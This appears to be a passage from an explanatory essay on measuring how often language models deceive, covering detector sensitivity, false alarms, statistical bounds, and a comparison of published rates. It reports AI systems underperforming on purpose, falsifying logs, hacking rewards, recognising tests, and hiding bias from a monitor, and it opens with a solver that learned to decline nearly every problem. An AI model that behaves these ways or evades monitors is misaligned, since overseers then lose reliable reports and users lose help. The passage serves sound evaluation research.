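In another version of the experiment, the solver trained alone and received a reward for declining to answer, and it learned to decline almost every time. Giving generous credit for admitting failure can lead to this. Under the changing rewards, the solver avoided that extreme but still became cautious. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, it submitted wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84% under the simple fixed rewards. The programs it submitted were right more often, but it declined so many problems that it solved fewer overall.

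The researchers scored each attempt 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed. If the auditor catches more than 73% of wrong programs, submitting a program that is certain to fail scores higher on average than declining. The control program searched for rewards that led to high scores, so with a good enough auditor it could have favoured rewards that encouraged the solver to submit programs that did not work.

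## Estimating the deceptive outputs that nobody caught

In the lie-detector experiments, the researchers could count the undetected lies because they knew the true answer to every question. A developer checking ordinary outputs knows only how many deceptive ones the checks caught. Suppose a language model produces 10 million outputs and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are deceptive. The evaluator checks a random 5% of all outputs, which include 500 of the deceptive ones. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the evaluator catches 400 of those 500, leaving 9,600 deceptive outputs uncaught.

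The evaluator would also catch 400 if there were 40,000 deceptive outputs and its checks recognised only a fifth of those they examined. To estimate the total, it divides its catches by the detection probability, *q* = *c* × *s*, where *c* is the fraction of outputs it checks and *s* is the sensitivity, the fraction of checked deceptive outputs it recognises. Here that gives 400/0.04 = 10,000. The evaluator knows *c* because it chose it, but it has to measure *s*. If the true sensitivity is half the measured one, the true total is twice the estimate.

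### Correcting for imperfect checks

Checks also flag some honest outputs, so not every flag is a catch. If the evaluator checks outputs at random, the share it flags is *xs* + (1 − *x*)*f*. Solving for the deceptive share gives

*x* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 130 of 10,000 random outputs. The estimated share of deceptive outputs is (1.3% − 1%)/(80% − 1%), or about 0.4%. Most of the flags are false alarms, since the evaluator would flag about 100 outputs even if all of them were honest.

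This estimate is uncertain. By chance alone, another 10,000 outputs from the same language model could easily produce anywhere from 108 to 152 flags, giving estimates from 0.1% to 0.7%. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.3% instead of 1%, the deceptive share could be zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points requires about 10,000 outputs that the developer knows to be honest.

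Having experts review every flagged output mostly solves the problem of false alarms. If they read the 130 flagged outputs and confirm that 30 are deceptive, the estimate is 30/(10,000 × 0.8), again about 0.4%, with no need for the false-alarm rate. But the experts don't see the deceptive outputs that the check missed, so the estimate still depends on the 80% detection rate. The checked outputs must also be chosen at random. An evaluator that checks only suspicious outputs will find a higher rate of deception than in the rest, so it can't apply that rate to all outputs.

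### When checks find nothing

If *n* random checks find no deceptive output, the deceptive share may still be above zero. The chance of finding none is (1 − *xs*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*nxs*). This falls to 5% when *nxs* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the deceptive share is below about

3 / (*ns*).

If 3,000 checks with a sensitivity of 0.8 find no deception, up to 0.125% of outputs could still be deceptive, which is 12,500 in 10 million. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take 37,500 checks that find no deception.

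Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a more demanding version of this bound. They found no unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and calculated that they could rule out any new kind with a rate above about 0.003%. The simple formula gives 0.0004% for a sample of that size with perfect checks. Their figure is higher because they expected to notice a new kind only after ten examples and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also assumed that they would never miss a kind with at least ten examples. If they recognised only half of the examples, the lowest rate they could rule out would double. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

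### How many flags are right

When the deception rate *x* is lower, a smaller share of the check's flags are correct, even if the check stays the same. That share is *xs*/(*xs* + (1 − *x*)*f*). The table assumes a sensitivity *s* of 0.8, a false-alarm rate *f* of 1% and 100,000 random checks.

| Deceptive share *x* | Deceptive outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
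| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

When 0.1% of outputs are deceptive, reviewers read about twelve flagged honest outputs for every flagged deceptive one. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%. A stricter cut-off could lower it that far, just as it reduces false alarms for a bird that meets few mimics, but the check would then miss more deceptive outputs.

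Applying the share of correct flags from a test set to real use is therefore risky. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that release, describes a monitor that reads a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1% from the reasoning version of GPT-5. On a labelled set of conversations, 81% of its flags were correct, and its sensitivity was 84%.

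OpenAI does not say how much of the labelled set was deceptive. If half of it was, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 20%, and the monitor should have flagged at least a fifth of GPT-5's responses. It flagged fewer, so either less than about a tenth of the set was deceptive, or honest responses in ordinary use are easier to recognise than those in the set.

The false-alarm rate in ordinary use must have been below 2.1%, but the estimates depend heavily on its exact value. With no false alarms, the deceptive share would be 5.7% for o3 and 2.5% for GPT-5. With a rate of 1%, the shares would be 4.6% and 1.3%, and with 2% they would be 3.4% and 0.1%. The reduction in deception from o3 to GPT-5 could therefore be from about half to nearly all.

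### Lies unlike the known ones

Developers usually measure a check's sensitivity on known deceptive outputs, which someone either caught earlier or wrote on purpose. The outputs that nobody caught are therefore probably harder to recognise. The difference can be very large if the language model was trained against the check, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a monitor of the company's internal coding agents. The monitor rates the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 21 transcripts that they had labelled as severity 3, and it rated them 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs. The figure was 69% for 63 borderline transcripts.

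They then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a kind that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of severity-3 cases as at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them as 3, so most would not have reached the human reviewers. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that pass on unusual cases with lower ratings. The test on known cases was also small, with 21 transcripts. Even a monitor that flagged all of them every time could, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 13% of similar ones.

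Using several checks does not help if they all fail on the same outputs. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the researchers told more than 80 language models to answer dangerous requests with instructions that looked harmful but would not work. One fake answer explained how to make two chemicals that do not exist. The fakes fooled every automatic judge that read only the output, and more capable language models wrote more convincing fakes. Detectors that read the language model's internal activity could still recognise the dishonesty. The judges' task was to recognise harmful instructions, not lies, so the result is better evidence that checks share weaknesses than of how often deception detectors fail.

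Shared weaknesses also undermine a standard way of estimating how many deceptive outputs nobody found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Two evaluators could do something similar by checking the same 10,000 outputs. Suppose the first finds 40 deceptive outputs, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first evaluator found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%, so its 40 are probably about 80% of the total, which would then be about 50. Together they found 46, so about four remain unfound. But if there were another 50 deceptive outputs of a kind that neither evaluator could recognise, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 50.

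Human reviewers may also miss a larger share of lies when lies are rare. People searching for something, such as a weapon in X-rays of luggage, miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The effect may not be equally strong when people read text, but a reviewer who recognises 80% of lies in a test set that is half lies could do worse when one output in a thousand is a lie. If the reviewer caught only 50% in practice, the 400 catches in the first example would imply 16,000 deceptive outputs instead of 10,000. A developer could measure the effect by mixing a few known lies into the reviewers' ordinary work.

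### Disagreement about what counts as a lie

Sensitivity also depends on which test examples really are lies, and researchers disagree about this. They often get examples by giving a language model a fictional role that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether the model is then trying to mislead anyone or only playing a character. They also show that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its other answers may still be honest in that context.

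Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 supposed lies, but 50 of the 100 are role-play and the detector flags all of those. It then flags only 30 of the 50 genuine lies. Its sensitivity to genuine lies is therefore 60%, and an estimate of the total number of lies that assumes 80% is a quarter too low.

Smith and colleagues also discuss a language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, and the monitor did not notice. This could be a plan to hide information from the monitor or only a learned habit. A definition based on effects could count the summaries as deceptive in both cases, but a detector of deliberate deception should flag them only in the first. Two developers with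 equally good detectors could therefore publish different rates for the same outputs.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried to find out what a language model believes by asking the same question in different contexts. In one of their five settings, they selected questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when asked neutrally but incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user wanted to cause harm, so the wrong answers were probably not mistakes.

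Results were less clear in another setting, where the researchers trained a language model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they had it continue conversations in which it had given a wrong solution, it acknowledged the error 77% of the time. But it also described 40% of its correct solutions as wrong, so these admissions are weak evidence that it knew which answers were false.

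Their best lie detector scored a random lie higher than a random honest response 88% of the time, on average. If the scores had the same bell-shaped spreads as the wasps and mimics in the earlier calculation, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses would catch only 25% of lies. If 0.1% of responses were lies, about one in 40 flagged responses would be a lie. Comparing a model's reports with logs avoids having to determine what the model believed, but most conversations have no log.

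### Language models that recognise a test

Instead of checking real outputs, developers can measure deception in tests where they know the correct answer. This works only if the language model behaves in the tests as it does in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and their colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of existing tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. These results show that GPT-5.2 can recognize tests when asked directly, but they don't show that it behaves differently in them.

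A language model's reasoning during tests is more direct evidence that it recognises them. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test in 27% of transcripts from scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how the researchers would grade it in 48% of samples. If a model deceived in 1% of ordinary cases but only 0.2% of cases it recognised as tests, and it recognised 99% of tests, the measured rate would be about 0.2%.

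Tests can also make deception look more common than it is, because researchers choose situations that provoke it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5 would falsify logs. The rate was 3.4% when the instructions stated a goal and 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. Neither figure is an estimate of how often GPT-5 would do this for ordinary users.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by simulating real use. They took past conversations with an older language model, removed the last response, and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 responses. The actual rate after release was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2.

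Other predictions were much worse. In "calculator hacking", a language model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, which also included content such as hate speech, the predictions were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The researchers attribute many of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix. They also used the same graders for the predictions and the outcomes, so any lies the graders could not recognise are missing from both. An accurate prediction therefore gives little information about the graders' sensitivity.

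### Published rates of deceptive outputs

Published rates differ by a factor of several thousand. Besides the sources above, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven language models on software tasks. The table lists what the researchers counted and who or what did the counting. Each rate in the third row is the sum of the rates for eight deception categories, so it is an upper limit if some responses belong to more than one.

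| Source | What they counted | Rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Deceptive responses in conversations typical of real use | o3 4.8%, GPT-5 2.1% | Monitor with 84% sensitivity on a labelled set |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Deceptive responses in real use before release | GPT-5.1 7.7%, GPT-5.2 1.6% | Monitors of the chain of thought |
| Williams, Sheahan and colleagues | Deceptive responses in ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 0.95%, GPT-5.4 1.13% | GPT-5 graders, with no correction for misses |
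| OpenAI, April 2026 | Severity-3 misbehaviour of any kind by internal coding agents | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 0.01% | Monitor with 97.6% sensitivity on 21 known cases |
| Apollo Research | Falsified logs in a constructed test | GPT-5 3.4% or 21% | Outside evaluator |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | Misleading the user about conflicting software requirements | 49.9% across seven language models | One language model, Kimi-K2.6 |

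OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.2 differ by a factor of at least 1.7. The 1.6% figure comes from trials before release and includes reward hacking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used later conversations, left out those with attached files, and had different categories. Because the methods differ, the lower figure is not evidence that GPT-5.2 became more honest.

Comparisons within one row are safer if the monitor recognises deception equally well in both language models. OpenAI gave no sensitivity for the monitors behind the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 rates. In tests added to the report in April 2026, GPT-5.2's chain of thought was somewhat less informative than GPT-5's, and when GPT-5.2 deliberately underperformed, the monitor missed cases that seemed impossible to recognise from the reasoning. But sensitivity would have had to fall by about four fifths to explain the whole drop from 7.7% to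 1.6%, so the kinds of deception that the monitor recognises probably did become rarer.

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the deception rate in OpenAI's tests rose from 18% to 26% on impossible coding tasks and stayed at about 9% when web-browsing tools failed. When researchers removed the image that a question referred to, the rate rose from 34% to 54%, or to 89% if the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer. OpenAI attributes part of the missing-image increase to GPT-5.2 following the format instruction instead of admitting that it had no image. It also considers some of the coding cases arguably benign, because GPT-5.2 tried to build a missing program from scratch and did not falsely claim success.

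*SWE-DeceptionBench* has a similar problem of definition. Its "passive" deception rate of 64.3% counts cases where a language model helped a user with an openly deceptive aim, so the output deceives someone other than the user. GPT-5.5 had a passive rate of 44.2% but misled the user in only 2.5% of responses. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 0% and 3.3%. These percentages are consistent with 120 responses of each kind per language model. If that was the sample size, the 0% is compatible with a true rate of 2.5% on such tasks, even if the judge missed nothing.

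Changes over time make comparisons harder still. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI added unnecessary requests for confirmation and calculator hacking as categories of deception. OpenAI (2026) also updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, after publishing GPT-6 Astra's results on the old versions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6. A monitor could therefore flag fewer of Astra's responses even if Astra deceived as often as GPT-5.6.

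Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more during a single release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the language models during that time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations makes its graders wrongly flag facts as invented.

Independent researchers could make rates more comparable by giving every developer's language models the same conversations and using the same grader. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this on three GPT-5 versions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the WildChat rates differed from those in real use by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two versions would misbehave less in 64% of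 comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An error of a factor of 2.4 could easily hide the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but probably not a fivefold fall like the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.
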